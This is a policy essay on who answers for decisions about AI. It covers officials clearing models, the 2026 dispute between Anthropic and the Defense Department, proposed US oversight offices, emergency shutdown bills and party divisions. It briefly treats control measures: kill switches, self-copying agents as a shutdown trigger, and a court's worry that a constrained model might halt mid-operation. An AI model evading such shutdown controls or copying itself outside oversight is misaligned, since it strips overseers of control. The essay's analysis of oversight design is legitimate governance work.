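Suppose an official clears a model for release, the model contributes to a disaster six months later, and a legislative committee summons her. Bovens's elements are all present if she must attend and the committee can recommend her dismissal.

The committee should ask whether the official's decision was reasonable given what she knew, because the outcome is poor evidence of how well she decided. If she carefully clears 50 models and each has a 0.1% chance of causing an accident, the chance that at least one will is about 5%. A careless official may be lucky for years. A committee that meets only after disasters will therefore punish some good decisions and miss most of the bad ones. It would do better to review a sample of all her decisions every year, including refusals. If her refusals are never reviewed, she will learn to refuse too often, as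 overcautious drug regulators do.

Her answers may also shift the inquiry to someone else. If the company withheld a test result, its managers should explain why. If the law gave her ten days to assess a model that needed sixty, the legislators who set the deadline should explain it, though they may be reluctant to investigate themselves. If she has left office, no one can remove her, but a successor could still correct the decision by withdrawing the clearance, if the law allows it.

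### Signing hundreds of decisions a day

A benefits official might sign 300 decisions a day, all drafted by AI. She has legal authority to change any of them. Claimants can appeal, and her manager can question or dismiss her. Formally, she satisfies every part of Bovens's definition.

An official who must sign 300 drafted decisions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, she can check only 32. If 2% of the drafts are wrong, she receives about six wrong drafts a day and, checking at random, finds fewer than one of them on average. She is a moral crumple zone, because her signature makes her answerable for work she had no time to examine.

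It would be fairer to make her answer for something she can control. In a month of 20 working days she could properly check 640 randomly chosen decisions. She should find about 13 errors if the rate is still 2%, and about 26 if it has doubled, so she would probably notice the change and could be required to report it. The managers who bought the system and set the quota would answer for the errors that remain. A claimant would still need an appeal to someone with time to read the file, because an acceptable error rate does not help a person wrongly refused benefits.

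### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Both of those officials worked inside government. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) fought over whether a private supplier may limit what officials do with its model.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the defence department always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department still gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

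In autumn 2025, the department asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

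Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department then formally designated Anthropic a risk under two procurement laws.

Two courts have since reached different results:

- On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked the two wider bans. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, and the department had gone on negotiating with the company after calling it a threat.
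- On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority thought a supplier could be a risk whatever its motives, and that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant saboteurs, not a supplier that openly enforces its conditions.

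On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials supported the request, as Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

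The case for the government rests on accountability to the public. Voters can remove a president, and Hegseth answers to the president, Congress and the courts, but no voter can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth accused the company of seeking a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had wanted the department to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If so, an executive might have had to decide mid-operation without having to explain the result to the public. The appeals court also noted that Anthropic's training shapes each new version of Claude. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model would shut down during an operation.

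The argument for the supplier is that declining to sell something is not governing. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch, and Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the judges the government could choose not to buy the model.

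Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is a technical judgement a developer is well placed to make. It opposed mass surveillance partly because existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. That is a view about what the law should be, and the company has no more right than anyone else to decide that question for the country, though it can refuse to take part in the surveillance.

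These two positions are compatible as long as the government chooses its terms and the supplier chooses whether to accept them. They conflict if the supplier is indispensable, because its refusal then works as a veto. Anthropic does not seem to have been indispensable. A Palantir executive quoted in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) said that the department had replaced Anthropic's models by mid-October without any operational impact, although Palantir is itself a military contractor. The positions also conflict if the government punishes a refusal with more than the loss of the contract. Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic clearly went beyond that. Lin struck down the ban but accepted that the department could choose another vendor. The surviving designation is a closer case, but Henderson's warning about it is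 persuasive. Anthropic's replacement would know that it could also be designated a threat if it rejected the department's terms.

Hegseth did have to account for his decision. Courts obtained his reasons, questioned them and reversed part of what he had done. He got different verdicts from different courts, which Bovens observes can happen when officials answer to several forums that each apply their own standards. But Lin did not rule until six months after the bans began, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

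It is less clear who would answer for misuse of the model itself. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or enforce its contract terms by technical means, so even a signed agreement would have been a weak check. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the department's own officials first decide what is lawful, and the public seldom learns enough about a classified operation to challenge them. An official who used a model for illegal surveillance would probably answer only to a superior, an inspector general or a congressional committee with access to the records, if to anyone.

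## The offices that would oversee frontier AI

Officials have to explain their decisions about AI only if some office, court or committee has the right to ask. By December 2026, several governments had set up offices to oversee frontier developers or government departments' use of AI, and members of Congress had proposed stronger offices. The last three rows of the table describe bills that Congress has not passed.

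| Office | Who appoints the official | What they can learn | What they can order | How fast | Who can overrule or remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department | What companies agree to show | Nothing | By agreement | Commerce Secretary, president |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Governor, with state senate approval | Incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments | Nothing, though the attorney general can sue | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Governor |
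| New York's AI office, from January 2027 | Head of the state's financial regulator | Incident reports, ownership details | Filings and fees, while the attorney general can sue | Reports within 72 hours | Financial regulator, governor, courts |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Documents, and access to models for testing | Fixes, restriction or recall, through the Commission | No fixed deadline | Commission, EU courts |
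| UK AI Security Institute | Science ministry | What companies agree to show | Nothing | By agreement | Minister |
| Chief AI officer of a US agency | Head of the agency | The agency's own uses of AI | Safeguards, or waivers from them | No fixed deadline | Head of the agency, president |
| Australian accountable official | The agency | The agency's own uses of AI | Steps to carry out the government's AI policy | No fixed deadline | Head of the agency |
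| White House AI adviser | President alone | Whatever agencies and companies share | Nothing in their own name | Immediately, if the president agrees | President |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary in July, president with Senate approval in November | Incident reports, audits, evaluators' findings | Suspension of a model, and corrective orders in the November version | Evaluators must report imminent danger within 72 hours (July version) | President, courts |
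| SAFE AI Act | President, with Senate approval (Commerce Secretary) | Results from government evaluators inside companies | Blocked releases, limits on the growth of capabilities | Emergency orders almost immediately, most other powers after 18 months | President, courts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | President, with Senate approval (Homeland Security Secretary) | Incident reports | Slowing, suspension or shutdown | After consulting two other officials | President, courts |

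### Offices that mostly collect information

No statute establishes the American center. The Commerce Secretary formed it in 2025 from an earlier AI safety institute, and a later secretary could close it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to put the center into law. The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A separate bipartisan draft would have authorised $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A statute and a budget would protect the center from a hostile secretary, but the center would still need powers over companies that refuse to cooperate.

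Britain's institute is better funded but has no more legal authority. It is part of the science ministry, so a minister answers to Parliament for it. Companies can legally refuse to give it access to their models, so it has a reason not to embarrass the companies it examines.

California and New York can compel companies to submit the reports their laws require. In California, however, the office that receives incident reports cannot penalise the company. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the frontier law. Voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so the governor cannot dismiss the attorney general. This combines independence with democratic control unusually well, but an elected prosecutor may also prefer cases that attract publicity.

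California may go further and set its own baseline safety standards, as recommendations the state released on November 18 propose. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* lists the recommendations among proposals that would allow emergency shutdowns.

The EU AI Office is the only existing office in the table with a statutory route to withdrawing a frontier model. It is part of the European Commission, which formally takes the decision, and a developer can challenge that decision in the EU's courts. Political control is less direct, because the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission with a two-thirds vote but cannot dismiss the head of the AI Office. Dismissing the Commission over one bad decision about a model would be extreme, so the courts will probably matter more.

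### Officials who answer for government's own AI

Governments also use AI, and a regulator of developers may never see how they use it. The White House budget office told American agencies in April 2025 to appoint or keep a chief AI officer. For uses of AI with serious consequences, such as deciding who receives a benefit, agencies must test the system, assess its effects and monitor it. The chief AI officer can waive these safeguards for a particular use but must give written reasons and report the waiver to the budget office.

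The same officer is also supposed to promote AI within the agency, and someone who has spent a year persuading colleagues to adopt a system may be slow to find it unsafe. Written waivers help, because an inspector general or a congressional committee can later compare the stated reasons with what happened.

Since 2024, Australia has required most of its national agencies to name accountable officials, who are responsible for carrying out the government's AI policy and must tell the central digital agency about new high-risk uses. An agency may give the job to one person, divide it, or assign it to the chair of a committee. The original policy did not make these officials responsible for every use of AI in their agency, which was sensible because nobody at the top of a large department could check them all. A revised policy, in force since December 2025, also requires agencies to name an owner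 for each use within its scope. In the earlier example of a benefits official signing 300 AI-drafted decisions a day, the owner might have to explain why the agency set that quota.

Both systems leave out much of the most secret work. The American rules exempt national security systems, and Australia's policy excludes its defence department and intelligence agencies. A chief AI officer under these rules would therefore not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

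### An adviser whom the Senate does not confirm

A White House adviser can have more influence over AI than any of these officials and answer to almost nobody except the president. David Sacks took his post without a Senate vote, and the president could have dismissed him at any time. Presidents of both parties have claimed that their close advisers need not testify to Congress. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, does not cover White House staff whose only job is to advise the president. An adviser cannot lawfully order a company to do anything, but can persuade the president to. The president is then accountable for the order, though few people will choose a president because of one decision about AI.

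On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that its leaders include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The Senate held a confirmation hearing for Clayton in July, but that was for the intelligence post, not his role in the force. The force would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among other groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

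*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the force nevertheless gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline came less than three months after the force began, so the White House is moving faster than Illinois, which will not require its first audits until 2028. But a company that wants to challenge a demand from the force first has to find out which law, if any, supports the demand, and a later president could drop it without explanation.

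Congress has limited means of supervising such a body. Its members can request an explanation by letter, but a letter does not oblige officials to give one. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and the White House science adviser to ask for a comprehensive approach to AI safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*.

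### The FRONTIER Act in July

The FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed design for a federal office. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the cosponsors. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive incident reports, and license private evaluators called independent verification organisations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire one of these evaluators and give it access to unredacted records at any time.

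The evaluator would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Congress would therefore be letting private organisations decide how much risk is acceptable, as well as make technical findings, under rules set by an official whom the Senate had not confirmed.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the Under Secretary to revoke an evaluator's licence if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately safe. The evaluator could keep its licence if it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives evaluators a good reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable fault, which would make the important warnings harder to find.

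A more serious weakness in the July text's coverage is that the Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations but not lower it. Few models had exceeded that threshold by May 2026, and an official who found a dangerous model just below it would have to ask Congress to change the law.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill establishes the office in a single line of its definitions. That line has the Commerce Secretary appoint the Under Secretary but sets no term of office and no grounds for dismissal. Another LessWrong essay, *Congress moves at tech pace*, objects that the bill drops the whistleblower protection that was in an earlier draft. Employees could report a danger to the office but might lose their jobs for it. This is unfair to them, and it would also make the office less competent, because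 it would know less about what happens inside companies.

### The November revision

Trahan announced a revised version on November 19, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. The revision replaces the Under Secretary with an assistant secretary who needs Senate confirmation. The government would assign evaluators to developers instead of letting developers choose them. It could also order a company to correct a fault.

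An assistant secretary normally ranks below an under secretary, but this one would have to answer senators' questions in public before taking office. The Senate could reject a nominee, but confirmation would not check what the official did in office, since the president could still dismiss them. Confirmation can also leave a post empty for months, so the bill's value would depend partly on who could serve in an acting role until then.

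Having the office assign evaluators addresses companies' incentive to shop for a lenient one. A corrective order gives officials an option between doing nothing and stopping a model. If an evaluator found that a company kept poor records of its agents' actions, the office could require better ones without taking the model away from customers.

The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own frontier safety duties in the areas it covered, though state attorneys general could have received reports and enforced the federal rules. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. Companies therefore have more than one authority to satisfy, but a state can act if a federal official ignores a danger. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

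### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act relies more on government staff. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on November 19 and a draft of the text on December 2. Jacobs describes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). States could adopt stronger protections.

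According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before customers or the companies' own staff use them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require companies to limit how quickly capabilities grow and to maintain human oversight of development. In effect, it could prohibit fully automated AI research.

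That would turn an office with no power to give orders into one that could control the pace of a major industry. Congress would have authorised it, which would give the center a better claim to decide than a company has. But a broad instruction to limit the growth of capabilities would leave the center to make the hardest choice, which is how much medical and economic progress to delay for a given reduction in risk. Congress could keep more of that choice for itself by capping the length of any delay.

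Most of the bill's powers would begin 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Until then, the government would have to rely on the emergency power, and an official with few staff and no standard tests would have to decide whether to use it.

Government testing still has some advantages. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would start with government testing and hand some of it to approved private firms if a healthy market develops. This order seems right, because a government that has done the testing itself will more easily notice when a private evaluator is doing it badly.

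### What happens when the office is late

The proposals differ on whether a company could release a model before testing is finished. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's June proposal would let a company release its model if the federal center missed its deadline.

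If companies submit 30 models a year and the office can test only 20, OpenAI's rule would let 10 models a year reach the public without a completed test, which gives companies a reason to submit many models at once. Under a licensing rule, those 10 models would wait and the queue would grow by 10 each year, giving officials great power over whichever company they choose to test last. Publishing the queue and testing the most capable models first would reduce both problems, but only more staff would remove them.

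### Emergency orders and their expiry

The July FRONTIER Act places unusually careful limits on emergency power. An evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a preliminary finding, without notice if there is no time for it. That order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a full written finding and expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with another full written finding.

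A developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress receives every order and a report every six months on the use of the power. Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a deliberate breach would be a crime. The threat of prosecution matters because $10 million a day is small compared with the revenue of a company like Anthropic, which was on course for about $178 million a day by August.

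Expiry dates help because courts can be slow. Judge Lin ruled on the government's ban on Anthropic's products six months after it began. If a suspension costs a company $20 million a day, a mistaken 45-day order costs it $900 million. Without an expiry date, the same order would cost about $3.6 billion if a court took six months to rule. A dishonest secretary could keep renewing an order, but each renewal would require new reasons that a judge could examine.

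The bill would make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would find it harder to avoid the hearing and the time limits, but they could still try to cite a different reason. The June export controls on Anthropic's models came from a separate body of law, so the clause might not have prevented them.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Homeland Security Department. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the bill on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The department could order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).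 Companies would also have to build and maintain the means to slow, suspend or shut down their models.

The technical requirement is the bill's most useful part. A shutdown order achieves little if the company cannot find every running copy of a model, and regular drills would reveal that problem before an emergency. The company still could not shut down copies of an open-weight model that strangers have already downloaded. The consultation is a weaker safeguard than the FRONTIER Act's expiry dates, because all three officials serve the same president. A company could ordinarily ask a court to review a shutdown order, but general administrative law does not make such orders expire. Congress could not pass both July bills unchanged, since one gives Homeland Security a power that the other reserves for Commerce.

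The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "due process", but their November announcement gives no time limit for emergency orders. Copying the 45- and 90-day limits would address much of the worry about abuse without slowing the first order. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that in September Senate negotiators were also considering a power to block unsafe models and a legal duty of care for AI companies.

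Time limits do not settle when officials may act. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which leaves much room for disagreement. Bureau of AI argues that such powers need testable triggers. A rule could list a few, such as an agent copying itself outside its developer's control, and require stronger evidence for anything not on the list. If the list were too rigid, officials could not act against a danger its drafters had not foreseen. According to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the bill after the break-in.

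### One head, a commission or a committee

All of these bills put emergency decisions under a single cabinet secretary. If the secretary wrongly stops a model, or fails to stop one that causes a disaster, it is clear who is responsible. The president can dismiss the secretary immediately, and voters can punish the president. But the same chain of command would also let a president tell the secretary to suspend a critic's model and ignore an ally's.

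A commission of five members with fixed terms would be harder to use that way, because someone would have to persuade three of them. It would also be slower, and after a mistake each member could blame the others, though publishing every member's vote and reasons would help show who was responsible. A commission offers less protection if the president can dismiss its members at will. Fixed terms also mean that voters who elect a new president may wait years for a new policy.

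How independent an office should be depends on its job. A single secretary is suited to issuing a 45-day emergency order, because speed matters and the order soon ends. Decisions about safety standards and evaluators' licenses affect every company for years and are seldom urgent, so a more independent body would be better suited to making them. The evaluators who report dangers need the most protection from dismissal, because neither a secretary nor a court can act on a finding that someone has suppressed.

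A proposed Senate select committee on AI would strengthen the Senate's questioning of companies and officials, but it would not be a regulator and could not suspend a model. If the Senate gave it subpoena power, it could summon executives and officials and demand documents, and its staff could learn enough to recognise a poor answer. Several committees now share responsibility for AI, so an official can satisfy one without being questioned by another. The Senate created its intelligence committee as a select committee in 1976, after investigations exposed illegal spying on Americans.

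One drawback of a specialised committee is that companies would know exactly which senators to lobby. The resolution that creates a select committee determines how long it lasts. The Senate's Watergate committee finished its work and closed in 1974, but an AI committee would need to last long enough to compare officials' predictions with the results of their decisions. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. The FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills, introduced in July, will lapse if they do not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will then have to reintroduce them.

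## How the parties divided over frontier AI

Whether Congress passes any of these bills depends mostly on the two main parties, whose leaders were further apart on AI at the end of 2026 than in early 2023. Three terms help describe the change: polarisation, in which the parties' positions move apart; sorting, in which supporters line up with their party's position by changing their minds or their party; and factional division, which is disagreement within a party.

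On frontier AI, presidents polarised early, while members of Congress mostly kept disagreeing within their own parties. Polarising is different from sorting. Suppose half of each party's legislators favour compulsory testing of AI models. If all the supporters of testing ended up in one party, the parties would have sorted, even though nobody held a more extreme view than before. If that party then demanded a ban and the other stopped supporting even voluntary tests, the parties would also have polarised.

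### Biden's order and SB 1047

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. That December, Donald Trump promised to cancel the order, and the Republican platform of July 2024 included the same promise.

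Congress was less divided along party lines. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ran a series of private forums on AI in autumn 2023 with one Democratic and two Republican colleagues. In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed an independent body to license developers of the most advanced models. Two months later, John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced a milder bill that relied largely on companies certifying their own compliance. The two pairs disagreed about how far to trust companies. Neither proposal became law.

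The 2024 fight over California's SB 1047 took place mainly among Democrats. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", and eight California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, urged Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, to veto it. Elon Musk, who was campaigning for Trump, supported it. The Democratic legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

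Newsom objected that SB 1047 judged models by their size and cost, so it could miss a small model put to a dangerous use. A year later he signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which kept the safety plans but dropped the audits. California Democrats were therefore divided more over how to regulate an industry their state depends on than over whether to regulate it, and a politician's party was often a poor guide to their view of SB 1047.

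### Preemption divides Republicans

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. This was a simple case of polarisation, as the White House went from requiring reporting to not requiring it.

Republicans then disagreed over whether federal law should preempt, or override, state AI regulation. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill, with no federal safety rules to replace the state rules it would block. Seventeen Republican governors objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, moved to delete the ban, and on July 1 the Senate agreed, 99 to 1.

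The margin exaggerates how much the senators agreed. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort to pass the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. Some senators wanted to protect children or artists, and others wanted to protect their states' authority. The vote is good evidence that Republicans would not suspend state laws without getting something in return, but it does not mean that 99 senators wanted rules for frontier models.

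The White House tried again that autumn to get preemption into the annual defence bill, and Congress again left it out. On December 11, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. Under the order, states with listed laws could lose some of their federal broadband money.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and Congress has passed no frontier safety law. The order could still discourage state legislators who don't want a lawsuit, but New York's governor signed that state's frontier law the same month, and Illinois followed in July 2026. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) argues that a successful ban would have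 erased those two laws and California's before they took effect.

### The Great American AI Act

Trahan, a Democrat, had earlier tried to trade some preemption for federal rules. On June 4, 2026, she and Republican Jay Obernolte, with two more members from each party, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, though they could still regulate how people use AI.

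The line between development and use is not clear-cut. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. Neither law is mainly about catastrophes. Her office also said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety measures in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal version. However, the states could not raise that federal standard when a new danger appeared.

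Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned the floor for state laws into a ceiling. His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts against Trahan's position. The AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation, and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the preemption clause.

House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft the day it appeared, because it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The next week, Ted Lieu of California, one of the commission's leaders, said the statement represented only the commission's view, not the party's, and that he agreed with Trahan about the urgency. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that Republican support was incomplete too. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted preemption but said he would look to a different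 committee for the legislation.

The sponsors had found a compromise that neither side's leaders wanted to adopt. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, dropped much of the larger draft and limited preemption to frontier safety. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), they argued that uniform rules would prevent a patchwork of state laws and that obligations should grow with the size of the developer.

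### Trump and the Democrats in September 2026

When the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September, Trump blamed "negative forces" for warning of dangers that he said would not occur. In a September 14 post, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to the investigations and impeachments of his first term, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Speaker Mike Johnson was more open to acting and said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but the House left for a six-week recess without one.

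Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but disagreed about the remedy. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, called a meeting of his members to discuss what to do, and former President Barack Obama privately urged the party to make AI a priority. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews, and Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a select committee with subpoena power. Basu thought the distance between Trump and the Democrats made a federal agreement almost unimaginable, probably until early 2029.

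Some Republicans moved in the opposite direction from Trump. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, said that Anthropic's warning had convinced him "we must slow down development". Hawley opened an investigation into AI's existential risk. He and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their 2025 bill for a federal programme to evaluate and monitor advanced AI, telling congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, and Klobuchar were working on a narrower plan that would require companies to test for and report catastrophic risks.

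The two parties' leaders had therefore polarised over whether the danger was real, but neither party had settled on what the law should be. Trump's actions were less consistent than his posts. His administration had set up voluntary testing, restricted Anthropic's newest models and, in October, told frontier developers to hire outside auditors. Trump would have had little reason to do any of this if he believed the whole danger was invented.

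### Democratic plans for January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control of them in January 2027. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) lists proposals that would do quite different things:

- Schumer, who expects to become majority leader again, puts consumers' electricity bills and the growth of data centres among his priorities.
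- Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models, and a separate law making clear that companies can be liable when AI systems act harmfully.
- Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath.
- Abdul El-Sayed, the newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency with power to police AI developers.
- Lofgren, who opposed SB 1047 and hopes to chair the House Science Committee, wants "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation".

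Lieu's commission had also promised Jeffries a framework by the end of 2026. These plans could all pass, but they would compete for committee time and Republican votes. A bill that lowers electricity prices near data centres would be popular but would not make any model safer. Trahan now calls requirements like those in the July FRONTIER Act "table stakes", and her revised version would also make companies report near misses.

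In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects a stronger bill than July's to pass in the first few months of 2027, one that makes testing and approval compulsory for the most powerful models. On the morning after the election, he thought the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. With those numbers and everyone voting, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

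Trump's signature therefore matters more than the first four senators. Hashim thinks the defeat and the companies' softer opposition might persuade him to sign. Trump responded two days later by offering to work with states that "want to become RICH" from AI, which gives little indication of whether he would. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year, though Republicans failed with that tactic in 2025, when they controlled both chambers. Even a new federal law may leave much to the states, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, does not expect the midterms to end the patchwork of state laws.

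### The factions and the arguments they borrow

Party labels hide much of this. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, divides the participants into six groups. One focuses on bias and discrimination in AI and has taken a smaller part in the fight over frontier models. The other five each combine parts of the market, institutional and precautionary positions.

| Faction | Examples | Main argument | Position it mostly draws on |
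|---|---|---|---|
| Technology investors on the right | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks | AI brings abundance, and regulation protects incumbents and helps China | Market |
| Populist conservatives | Josh Hawley | Large technology companies cannot judge their own products | Institutional, with some precaution |
| Safety advocates | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so its makers need binding rules now | Precautionary and institutional |
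| Progressive opponents of corporate power | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar | A few rich companies should not control AI | Institutional, with a ban for superintelligence |
| Dealmakers | Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan | One national standard can reduce risk without a patchwork of state laws | Institutional, with a market worry about compliance costs |

The investors' support for preemption is in tension with their view that no central authority knows enough to regulate AI. If they are right, Congress should hesitate before imposing one answer on fifty states that could each try something different. Their best reply is that Hayek wanted to leave decisions to buyers and sellers, not to state legislatures, and that in a national market the strictest large state can end up setting everyone's rules. This is a fair argument for a federal standard but a poor one for the 2025 moratorium, which contained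 no such standard.

Sacks and Trump disagree about what regulation would do to the leading AI companies. Sacks suspects that the companies want it for their own advantage, while Trump asked in his September post when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". A rule might protect a company or ruin it, depending on how Congress writes the rule, but opponents cannot assume that the same rule would do both.

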